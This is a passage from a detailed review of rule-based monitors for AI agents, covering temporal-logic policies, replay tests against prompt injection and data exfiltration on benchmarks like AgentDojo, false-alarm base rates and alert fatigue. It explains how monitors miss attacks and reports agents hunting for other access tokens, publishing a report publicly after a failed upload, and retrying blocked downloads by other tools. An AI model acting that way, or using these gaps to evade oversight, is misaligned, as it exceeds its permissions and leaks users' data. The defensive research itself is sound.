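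Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with a combination. They also wrote the same policy as ordinary program code and as instructions to a language model. All three versions judged every scenario correctly. When the researchers removed the combination rules from the program code, it still judged all 12 single actions correctly but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 combinations. When they removed the explicit rules from the language model's instructions, its accuracy fell to 75%.

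The researchers caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show only that the policy does what they intended. Even so, the choice of language made no difference to the verdicts as long as the rule about combinations was there. A policy written in a logic language is easier for people to read and check than nested program code.

A separate test compared explicit rules with a risk score, but for deciding whether to install a tool rather than for judging a sequence of commands. With the most detailed evidence, the score rejected all 8 malicious tools but also 5 of the 8 harmless ones, while the explicit rules rejected 7 malicious tools and 2 harmless ones. With slightly less evidence, the two methods tied. Sixteen tools are too few to settle which method is better.

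### Rules that require a step

The rules so far forbid a combination. Other rules demand one, such as "get approval before you export anything". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system whose rule language has operators for this purpose. The most useful one here is `Before`:

> `Before(P, condition 1, Q, condition 2)`

Each time the agent calls tool P in a way that meets condition 1, it must already have called tool Q at least once in a way that meets condition 2. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Leaving out the conditions, the translation is:

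> ∀*t* (P occurs at *t* → ∃*t′* < *t* such that Q occurs at *t′*)

One Agent-C example is a rule for an online shop's customer-service agent. Before opening an order, the agent must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C finds the order's owner in the shop's own records rather than in the log. In one test without Agent-C, another guardrail, which uses a language model to judge whether the agent follows a written policy, let the agent disclose an order to an unidentified user.

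For the inventory example, an approval rule might be:

```
Before(upload(file = x), True, approve(file = y), x == y)
```

`True` makes the rule apply to every upload. If the user never approves anything, the rule denies both step 1 and step 3. If the user approves `scratch/report.txt` at the start, the rule allows both, because the approval specifies the file but not its contents, and `Before` accepts any earlier approval. To deny only step 3, the rule would have to require an approval that applies to one upload or one version of the file.

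To forbid the leak directly, Agent-C's language can negate its `Seq` operator, which means that one call occurs and another follows:

```
not Seq(copy(source = s, destination = d), s == "data/servers.csv",
        upload(file = f), f == d)
```

This is the one-copy rule again. It denies step 3 in the short trace and misses it in the longer one.

If the log is incomplete, a rule that forbids a combination can allow a leak. For example, the negated `Seq` rule finds no match when the monitor misses the copy at step 2. A rule that requires a step can instead block a legitimate action, as when the monitor misses an approval and the `Before` rule denies an upload that the user had permitted.

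Requirements can also forbid more than their author meant. Kamath and colleagues warn that this can happen when rules combine several `Before` conditions. Suppose one rule requires a review before any export, and another requires an approval before any review. The author may only want to control exports, but the rules also forbid a review without an earlier approval, even if no export follows.

The `After` operator requires one action to follow another. `After(open file, close file)` means that whenever the agent opens a file, it must later close the same file. A similar rule could require the agent to delete every temporary copy of the inventory. The monitor cannot enforce this at the moment of copying, since the agent may still delete the copy later. Agent-C therefore allows a call as long as some continuation of the session could satisfy all the rules. If the agent tries to finish without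 deleting the copies, Agent-C ends the session with an error. `After` can thus reveal that a required step was skipped, but if that step is a check on an upload, the data has already left by the time the rule fails.

Agent-C applies these rules while the model is still generating a tool call. It adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. Agent-C can go back to a particular point in the call if the model's internal probabilities are available, but it has to request the whole call again from a commercial model accessed over the internet.

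Kamath and colleagues tested this on the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench. Compliance with the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows almost directly from the design, since Agent-C blocks any call that violates the formula. The agents also completed slightly more tasks within the policy, which is a more telling result. That rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In these tasks, however, every tool had a name and explicit arguments, such as an order number. An agent that works through a shell gives the solver much less to check unless another monitor first identifies what each command did.

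## How many attacks do such rules catch in tests?

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded sessions. The rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks, but also 29% of harmless sessions. Two other research groups got much better results with more specific rules, but their tests were easier because of the sessions they chose or the information they used to write the rules.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed the sessions through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against formulas in temporal logic.

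### The recorded sessions

Most of the sessions come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents against prompt injection. The four workplaces are a bank account, a travel agency, a Slack messaging workspace, and an office suite with email, a calendar and files. *AgentDojo* includes 97 tasks for the user and 27 goals for the attacker, such as sending as much of the user's money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 combinations. After each attacked session, a program checks the workplace to see whether the attack succeeded.

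Kekatos and colleagues based their main figures on sessions in which the agent was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with no defences. Of these sessions, 6,680 contained a planted instruction and 123 did not. Each task-and-goal pair appears in about ten attacked sessions on average, with different attack wordings, so these sessions are less varied than you might expect from their number.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) differs in assuming that the attacker is the person instructing the agent, perhaps using a stolen account. Language models planned the attack chains, which are two to six tool calls long, and then checked that each call worked in a simulated environment. STAC contains no harmless sessions, so it can be used to measure recall but not false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues counted a chain as detected if a rule flagged its harmful last call.

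R-Judge contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe agent records. It is designed to test whether language models can recognise risks in these records (*R-Judge*, 2024), so many of the risks are in what the agent wrote rather than in what it did.

All of these collections include attacks other than exfiltration. AgentDojo's attacks, for example, also try to cause payments and deletions, and its agents use named tools such as `send_money` instead of a shell. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a rule that flags an agent for reading a password file and then contacting an unfamiliar server.

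### Five general rules

Each of the five rules covers one type of risky action and flags it unless the log contains an earlier approval. The types are:

- deleting or cancelling something
- turning off a protection
- paying or transferring money
- sending, sharing or uploading data
- changing a setting or operating a device

A session counts as flagged if at least one rule fires.

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
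|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless sessions |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The false-positive rate for AgentDojo is imprecise because there are so few harmless sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. Two other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains. This makes a software bug an unlikely explanation for the STAC figure, but it doesn't show that the rules themselves are good.

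Many of the missed STAC chains end in an action that none of the five rules covers, such as changing a calendar. Kekatos and colleagues attribute most of the misses in R-Judge to harms like misinformation and unsafe advice, which leave no telltale pattern of actions.

Kekatos and colleagues describe each of the 123 harmless AgentDojo sessions as a user task with no planted instruction, but AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks. The total would match if the set also included the 27 attacker goals, given to the agent as ordinary requests, and left out the one session that the researchers dropped because it had no tool calls. If so, in some of the "harmless" sessions the user asked the agent to do exactly what an attacker would want, and an alarm in such a session is not clearly false. The false-positive rate on the user tasks alone could then be anywhere from about 14% to 34%.

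### Why these results say little about order

As written, all five rules depend on the order of events. But the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. The 70.1% recall is in effect that of a rule about single actions, so it doesn't show whether looking at sequences helps.

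The results for each workplace reflect this:

| Workplace | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office suite | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, attackers and users both want the agent to move money, so the rules catch nearly every attack but also interrupt most of the legitimate work. In the travel sessions, few actions move money or send data out, so the rules rarely fire. The overall catch rate of 70.1% therefore depends heavily on how many attacks came from each workplace.

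The rule about sending, sharing or uploading data is the closest of the five to an exfiltration rule. Alone, it flagged 27.9% of the successful attacks and 10.6% of the harmless sessions. It probably catches a larger share of actual leaks, because the 27.9% is a share of all successful attacks, including those in which the attacker only wanted a payment or a deletion. The deletion rule had the best ratio of attacks caught to false alarms, flagging 15.9% of the successful attacks and 4.1% of the harmless sessions. The rule about turning off protections never fired, because none of the four workplaces has a tool for that.

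Results also varied by model, with recall ranging from 48.4% to 91.7% and the false-positive rate from 16.7% to 34.8% across the 22 models for which AgentDojo includes sessions run without defenses.

The list of keywords that sorts tools into types also affects the results. The monitor treated 595 calls to invite or remove Slack users as approvals because of the faulty approval keyword "ack". Each of these calls switched off the rules for the rest of its session. Correcting this error and a similar one involving a lookup tool raised recall in the Slack workplace from 40.3% to 63.9%, and overall recall from 61.6% to 70.2%. Kekatos and colleagues then stopped the monitor from treating lookups of past transactions as payments, which reduced the false-positive rate from 32.5% to 29.3% and left recall almost unchanged.

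The researchers report that they made these corrections after seeing their first results. The changes fix plain mistakes, so they don't look like an attempt to improve the score. But the monitor had given no sign of a problem, and an operator without labelled attacks might never have noticed that the rules were switching themselves off.

### How early the rules fired

A monitor that gates actions can still prevent an attack if a rule fires on the harmful call itself. If the monitor only sends alerts, the warning has to come early enough for a person to act on it. Kekatos and colleagues recorded when the first alarm came:

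| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| Only at the harmful call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

The STAC alarms come late because the earlier steps in its attacks are designed to look harmless. In AgentDojo, early alarms came a median of one tool call before the harmful one, and at most 13 calls before it. An agent can make its next call within seconds, so a person would often have no time to intervene.

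The 52.4% may also overstate how often the rules gave a real warning. Suppose the agent pays a bill that the user asked it to pay, and then follows a planted instruction to pay the attacker. The payment rule fires on the bill, which counts as an early alarm even though the rule has detected nothing about the attack. Because the rules raise so many alarms in harmless banking sessions, some of the early alarms in attacked sessions were probably also set off by harmless actions.

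### Checking who receives the money or email

The rule against payments to unknown payees makes better use of the log. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate it with two banking sessions in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate session, the payment goes to a supplier whose account number is in the transaction history. In the attacked session, the account number appears only in an email. The transfer looks like an ordinary payment in both cases, but the results of the earlier calls show which one to stop.

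The rule against emails to unknown recipients works the same way in the office suite.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment (banking) | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Payment to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Any export (office suite) | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Email to an unknown recipient (office suite) | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

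These figures are for one rule at a time, so they are lower than the banking and office figures for all five rules together.

The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms but lowered recall by about nine percentage points. Five fewer alarms in 25 sessions is not much evidence, so the researchers also pooled harmless sessions from all the available models. The payee rule cleared 75 of 700 banking sessions that the general rule had flagged, and the recipient rule cleared 37 of 1,376 office sessions.

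They report that both reductions are highly statistically significant. However, a rule with an extra condition can never fire more often than the original, so false alarms could not have risen. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate is more informative, because discarding alarms at random would leave it roughly unchanged. It rose from 1.80 to 2.92 for payments and from 2.79 to 3.61 for emails. The history in the log therefore helps separate attacks from ordinary work, and this is the part of the study that supports rules about sequences.

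The benefit shrinks when the other general rules remain active, because a session that the payee rule clears may still trigger one of them. Across all four workplaces and a larger pool of sessions, adding both checks lowered the false-positive rate from 29.0% to 24.2% and recall from 69.9% to 69.4%.

### ContrAgent

ContrAgent, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), had far fewer false alarms on the same benchmark. Each of its rules is a contract that combines an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, a contract might assume that a company's policy service supplies valid refund limits, and guarantee that the agent stays within them. If a contract fails, the operator can see whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault. ContrAgent turns each contract into a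 state machine, like the two-state machine for sensitive reads and external sends but often larger. The same machine can gate a live agent's actions or check a recorded session.

For AgentDojo, ContrAgent blocks a call that would change something if the call's target came from a tool's output, the user did not mention it, and it is not on the task's list of legitimate targets. Xiao and colleagues replayed sessions from 22 models and stopped each one at the first blocked call. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, so the contracts stopped about 71% of the attacks that would have worked. That is close to the recall of the five general rules, but ContrAgent's false-positive rate was only 0.8%.

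The list of legitimate targets explains much of this difference. Xiao and colleagues built it partly from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which specify the correct actions for each task. A company seldom knows these actions before its agent starts a task, so the 0.8% is closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect.

In a second version, the researchers derived contracts from the recorded attacks and tested them on those same attacks. Successful attacks fell to 1.7%, but the researchers caution that this result is only a diagnostic.

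Of the attacks that got past the first version, 82% involved no malicious tool call. For example, some planted instructions only distract the agent from its work, and others make it put the attacker's text in its reply to the user. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values, so the contracts had no untrusted target to flag.

On R-Judge, ContrAgent reached 87.0% recall and 97.0% precision, while the five general rules reached 23.6% recall. ContrAgent's result is hard to reconcile with Kekatos and colleagues' view that such rules can't catch most of R-Judge's unsafe records. The gap may arise partly because ContrAgent can also search the text of messages and tool results, and partly because Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risk types. Rules seem to do well when their authors know which risks to expect, but the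 test doesn't show how the contracts would handle an unlisted risk.

Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source monitoring software.

### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between rules about sequences and rules about single actions. The paper's system enforces the written instructions in an agent's *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. For example, a skill might tell the agent to validate an archive before deleting the original files.

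VIGIL first lists the actions, arguments and values that appear in a session. A language model then writes formal rules from the skill's instructions, using only the terms on that list. A solver, not the language model, decides whether the session breaks the rules.

The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 sessions. The agent broke a skill's instructions in 72 of them and did not in the other 80. They compared VIGIL with a language model that judged whole sessions and with AgentSpec and Progent, which judge one pending action at a time.

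| System | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (95.8%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| Language model as judge | 48 (66.7%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Progent | 40 (55.6%) | 47 (58.8%) |
| AgentSpec | 34 (47.2%) | 12 (15.0%) |

VIGIL's advantage nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, where its recall was 99.3%, compared with 96.7% for AgentSpec and 95.0% for Progent. Li, Chen and colleagues say this is because most AgentDojo violations are visible in a single call. That fits the earlier finding that general rules can catch many of these attacks without considering the order of events. AgentDojo may therefore be a poor test of whether sequence rules are worth having.

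The 152 sessions have the opposite bias. The researchers looked for skills whose instructions a monitor could check against a log. They labelled a session as a violation only if they could identify the events responsible, and they left out unclear cases. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the violations that are hardest for a monitor to detect. Many of the remaining violations were skipped checks or other procedural lapses rather than data theft, so the 95.8% does not estimate recall for exfiltration.

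Some of VIGIL's errors came from gaps in the log it checked, and others from the rules it generated. In one missed violation, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The tool-call log didn't record the two steps separately because both happened inside the script. In one false alarm, a skill's instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so the resulting rule flagged a change to a single event.

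Detection depended heavily on the arguments of the tool calls. Without the step that connects these arguments to the rules, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

They also tried VIGIL on 216 sessions with skills published by companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34, a precision of 77%. In one confirmed case, the agent passed a secret through a shell command in a way the skill package's own rules prohibited. The study gives no recall for these sessions, so the number of violations VIGIL missed is unknown.

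### What a replay cannot show

A replay uses a recording of what the agent did when nothing stopped it. A live agent whose action is blocked may try again, look for another way to do the same thing, ask the user, or give up, and the recording can't show which it would have done.

Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about what happens after the first block. Xiao and colleagues count the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. The first assumption may be too generous to the monitor, because the agent might carry out the attacker's instruction another way, and the second may be too harsh, because the agent might drop the harmful call and finish the user's task. Kekatos and colleagues make neither assumption and report only whether a rule fired. Successful attacks that their rules missed made up 8.6% of all attacked sessions, but the researchers warn against reading this as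 the success rate attackers would have against a live monitor.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on live agents, using SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures that permit some requests and forbid others. When ContrAgent blocked a call, it sent the agent the reason, and the agent could try again. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 90% of the permitted tasks with ContrAgent and 91% without a monitor. The share of forbidden requests it handled safely rose from 32% without a monitor to 98% with ContrAgent.

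In the healthcare tasks, the agent's success rate on permitted requests fell from 90% to 83% because it sometimes failed to retry after a block, even though it had received an explanation. A replay could not have shown how the agent responded to being blocked.

The researchers also replayed recorded SOPBench sessions through the same contracts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe sessions, far below what the live result would suggest. The agent's reaction to being blocked may not explain the gap, because the two tests used different sessions and different scoring. Still, a replay figure may not reliably predict how the same rules will perform on a live agent.

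Attackers cannot adapt to the rules in a replay of old sessions, because the people who wrote the planted instructions had never seen them. Debenedetti and colleagues consider a fixed set of attacks unsatisfactory for testing defences, because it is easy to build a defence that stops those attacks and fails against others. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks aimed at each new defence, but a replay doesn't use that feature. SOPBench doesn't test the rules against an adapting attacker either, because it measures whether an agent follows procedures and includes no attacker trying to get around the monitor.

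## Why do harmless agents set off the rules?

Coding agents also set off security rules outside tests, including rules that vendors wrote to catch human intruders. The security software company Sophos looked at a week of data from its customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* covers only alarms caused by programs an AI agent had started. It counts machines rather than alarms, so an agent that repeats a blocked command many times doesn't inflate the figures.

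Some of Sophos's rules block an action, while others silently record it. The company sorts both kinds by what an attacker would be trying to achieve:

| Attacker's aim | Share of blocking-rule hits | Share of silent-rule hits |
|---|---|---|
| Getting credentials | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Running code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Avoiding detection | at most 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Communicating with an outside controller | at most 4.1% | 34.0% |

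Credential access is the first half of a typical exfiltration rule, so its large share is a bad sign for rules of that kind.

The rule behind 42.6% of the credential hits fires when a program uses Windows' built-in decryption service to unlock the login data saved in a browser. One cause was GStack, a popular pack of skills for coding agents. Its skill for operating a web browser decrypts the saved browser data so that the agent can work in the user's session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but still thinks the rule should fire, since a thief who wanted the user's logins would do the same thing. A sequence rule probably wouldn't help here, because it would fire when a program reads a credential and then contacts a server, and an agent that unlocks browser data to use the web does both in that order.

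In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from python.org, the official site. It used `certutil`, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also download files. Attackers often download files with it, so Sophos blocked the command. The agent tried again one second later, made several more attempts about ten minutes after that, and then switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in download tool that attackers favour. A different rule blocked that too. A sequence rule for exfiltration would have avoided this false alarm, because the agent had not read anything sensitive first.

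Other hits are harder to dismiss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, closed a user's browser and ran a script that read the credentials stored in it. Cursor, another coding agent, wrote a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm what the script was for.

These figures come from one vendor and one week, and The Hacker News cautions that they are not an industry census. They are shares of alarms, and Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents without triggering anything, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from them. They also don't show how often an agent read a credential and then contacted an unfamiliar server. Sophos describes the data as a first pass and says the shift in what its rules catch is "not large yet".

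A separate review, Sophos's *Fake AI, real malware*, covers cases that the company's analysts investigated for customers in the year to the end of June 2026. Of the 86 cases tagged as involving AI, 34 were real attacks, 25 came from harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules, and 27 only contained an AI-related keyword.

Among alarms set off by a genuine agent's own actions, the harmless share may be much higher than in these totals, so the totals are not good evidence that most alarms about agents are real. Nearly all of the 34 attacks involved criminals passing off malware as AI software, such as a fake installer for Claude. In two cases, a poisoned software package ran on a customer's machine, but Sophos could not tell whether a person or an agent had installed it.

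### Why agents resemble intruders

Intruders often use programs already on the machine, because bringing in new ones risks detection. Security specialists call this "living off the land". This practice is one reason vendors watch behaviour as well as look for malicious files. According to The Hacker News, the security company CrowdStrike reported that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware.

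Agents use built-in programs simply because they work without being installed. Agents also write commands in ways that people seldom do. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to detect a text-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language. Agents now trigger that rule because they produce similar formatting during normal work.

Agents also resemble human attackers in their persistence. When a step fails, a simple script usually stops or repeats it, whereas a human attacker tries something else. Sophos treats this switching as what distinguishes a live attacker from a script, but agents now do it routinely. A monitor that blocks an action can therefore prompt the agent to try a second suspicious method and set off a second alarm, as happened with Codex.

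Agents also need credentials for much of their work. An agent can't fix a login without testing it, or publish code without access to the repository. When a credential fails, an agent may search the machine for another, much as an intruder would after breaking in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files and system settings for other access tokens.

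No attacker was directing that agent, but Anthropic would still want the search blocked, because the tokens might have been meant for a different task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar incident, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An operator who told the monitor to ignore everything a known agent does would miss leaks like this one.

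*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find AI agents that employees run without permission, compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script through the same shell, with the same pattern of network connections. The only difference was the remote service, since the agent was contacting a language model. Detectors that looked only at behaviour had to flag both programs or neither. The study's own detector distinguished them by checking whether the remote address belonged to a language-model provider.

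This identifies the agent but doesn't show whether it is doing anything wrong. As the study points out, an agent carries out its user's requests with its user's access rights, so the answer depends on whether someone has authorised its actions, which its behaviour doesn't show.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that check a company's security alarms. The practitioners called this kind of false positive a "benign trigger", meaning that the rule had correctly matched something that turned out to be legitimate. They distinguished benign triggers from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, and attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

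Both false alarms and benign triggers appeared in the AgentDojo tests. The monitor misclassified lookups as payments, and better keywords removed these false alarms. It also flagged payments that users had asked for. These were benign triggers, which better keywords could not have removed because the agent was in fact making a payment.

### Rare attacks and the base rate

A detector's precision falls as attacks become rarer. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed how serious this is for computer security. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real attacks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate.

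Axelsson's argument uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that an alarm is real. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, it is:

> precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are attacks and raise an alarm. The bottom is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless and raise an alarm. When *b* is very small, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so the false-positive rate largely determines the result.

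To apply this to agents, assume that 10 of every 100,000 sessions contain an attack. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. The other 99,990 sessions are harmless. With 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 29.3%, roughly what Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules achieved on AgentDojo, the calculation is:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.70 = 7
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.293 ≈ 29,300
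- Precision: 7 / 29,307 ≈ 0.02%, or about one real attack in every 4,200 alarms

The table compares this with three other detectors at the same attack rate.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% recall, 29.3% false-positive rate | 7 | about 29,300 | 0.02% |
| 100% recall, 5% false-positive rate | 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 71% recall, 0.8% false-positive rate | 7 | about 800 | 0.9% |
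| 70% recall, 0.007% false-positive rate | 7 | about 7 | 50% |

The second detector catches every attack, but it raises about 500 false alarms for each real one. The third has ContrAgent's figures from AgentDojo, which were close to a best case, yet fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real.

The last row shows the false alarm rate needed for half of the alarms to be real. If the detector catches 7 attacks, it can raise only 7 false alarms across the 99,990 harmless sessions, a rate of about 0.007%. That is roughly one in 14,000, or about 4,000 times fewer than the general rules produced.

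Even if attacks were ten times as common, the general rules would raise about 29,300 false alarms and only 70 true ones. For half of the alarms to be real, almost 30% of all sessions would have to be attacks. Axelsson remarked that a site with that many attacks would have a serious problem anyway.

The false-positive rate is a weaker part of the calculation, because it could be very different for an agent working in a company's code. But even at 22%, the lower end of the rate's confidence interval, the rules would raise about 22,000 false alarms.

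When the general rules flag a session, the chance that it contains an attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,200, or around 2.4 times the average. That could help someone decide which sessions to look at first, but it's weak evidence of theft.

Axelsson's example was a small site with a few dozen users, two intrusions a day, and a million log records a day. He assumed that each intrusion affected 10 records, so 1 record in 50,000 was part of an attack. If a detector had 70% recall and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 58% of its alarms would be correct. Even with 100% recall, only about two-thirds would be. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on intrusion detection was how well a system could suppress false alarms, rather than how well it could recognise attacks.

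A low false-alarm rate per tool call can also mean a much higher rate per session. Anthropic reports that the automated check in Claude Code, which uses a language model to decide whether an action may go ahead, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If an agent made 100 harmless calls that went through the check, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block would be 1 − 0.996<sup>100</sup>, or about 33%.

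A long-running agent gives a rule more chances to fire than a short one, even if each of its actions is equally safe. Errors probably cluster in certain sessions, so the share of sessions with a false alarm is likely to be lower than if errors were spread evenly. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a company that uses the check, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

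### What the alarms do to reviewers

Kekatos and colleagues say that a false-positive rate of 29.3% is too high for blocking actions, and that their general rules are better suited to flagging sessions for human review. At the assumed attack rate, however, reviewers would have to check about 29,300 sessions to find seven attacks.

Security teams already have more alarms than they can easily handle. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) collected alarms from one company's network during a week in which they also simulated an attack. Six rules in just one of the company's several security systems produced 15,060 alarms, more than 2,000 a day. The researchers think these alone might be more than the company's analysts could review.

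*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of overloaded analysts to miss real attacks among false alarms. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still names Axelsson's base-rate problem as one of the main causes of this fatigue.

Axelsson predicted that people would learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false, but he had no experiments from computer security to support this. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested part of the idea on 51 people, recruited mainly through a university. Each person judged 50 alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities too quickly to have traveled between them. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

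| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks passed on for investigation | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The extra false alarms made people slower and led them to escalate more harmless cases, but made no statistically significant difference to how many attacks they caught. One participant in the second group admitted to escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat.

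This is only weak evidence against Axelsson's prediction. The task took less than an hour and nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn that most of the alarms were false. The share of false alarms was also far below the 99.98% in the example of 100,000 sessions. The researchers mention an earlier phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting attacks, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

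Participants in the second group took an average of 21.4 seconds to judge each alarm from a short table of facts. At that speed, one person would need roughly 174 hours, or more than four working weeks, to judge 29,300 alarms. Reading the record of an agent's session would probably take much longer.

People who use agents face a similar problem when the agent asks for permission before each action. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and at some point the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

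Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most such requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. A permission request also differs slightly from an alarm because it appears whether or not anything looks suspicious. Still, we would expect the drop over a session if repeated harmless requests wear down people's attention.

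Data from ordinary use is consistent with this. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the comparison doesn't prove that they pay more attention to plans. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission requests.

When warnings go to the user instead of an analyst, a false alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. *Detecting Shadow AI* predicts that a detector that interrupts every software build will lose its users' trust within a day, but it presents this as a design principle, not a measured result.

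In 2013, attackers stole the card details of customers of the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had recently bought a detection system for $1.6 million, and it found the malware. A security team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, though they don't establish this. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. The researchers say many security teams do the same because frequent false alarms have made them unwilling to let a detector interrupt the business.

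## How are rules tuned and tested?

Operators draft a rule from a known attack, then run it silently on ordinary sessions to see how often it would interrupt people. They adjust it before letting it raise alerts or block actions, and test it again when the agents change. Most published evidence about this process comes from the makers of monitoring tools, and only some of it concerns sequences of actions.

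### Drafting a rule from an attack

A rule's author can start from the trace of a real leak or a simulated attack. To simulate an attack, the operator plants an instruction and a worthless key, then records what a test agent does. Suppose the agent lists a folder, opens `.env` (a common name for a file of keys and passwords), edits a function and posts the key to an outside server. The author keeps only the steps where the agent opens the file and posts the key, and replaces that server with "any server not on the approved list", since the next attacker will probably use a different one.

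*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) automates the drafting of rules for a SIEM, the system in which a company collects and searches its security logs. A testing program sends 40 fixed attacks to two deliberately vulnerable applications, 17 to a chatbot and 23 to a web shop. For each attack that gets through, a second program looks up the attack's category in a library of 23 templates and fills in the matching one. The resulting rule includes a link to the attack and is written in Sigma, a format that can be converted for many log-search systems. The drafting step uses no language model, so the same finding always gives the same rule.

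Every successful attack produced a rule, but Maiorano points out that a useless template would score just as well. Another early test built an attack record around a keyword from each rule and checked that the rule fired, which shows only that the software runs.

The harder test used 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests to language models. The results below are for the rules against manipulating a chatbot.

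| Version of the rules | Material | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | AdvBench | 0 of 50 |
| Revised | AdvBench | 30 of 50 |
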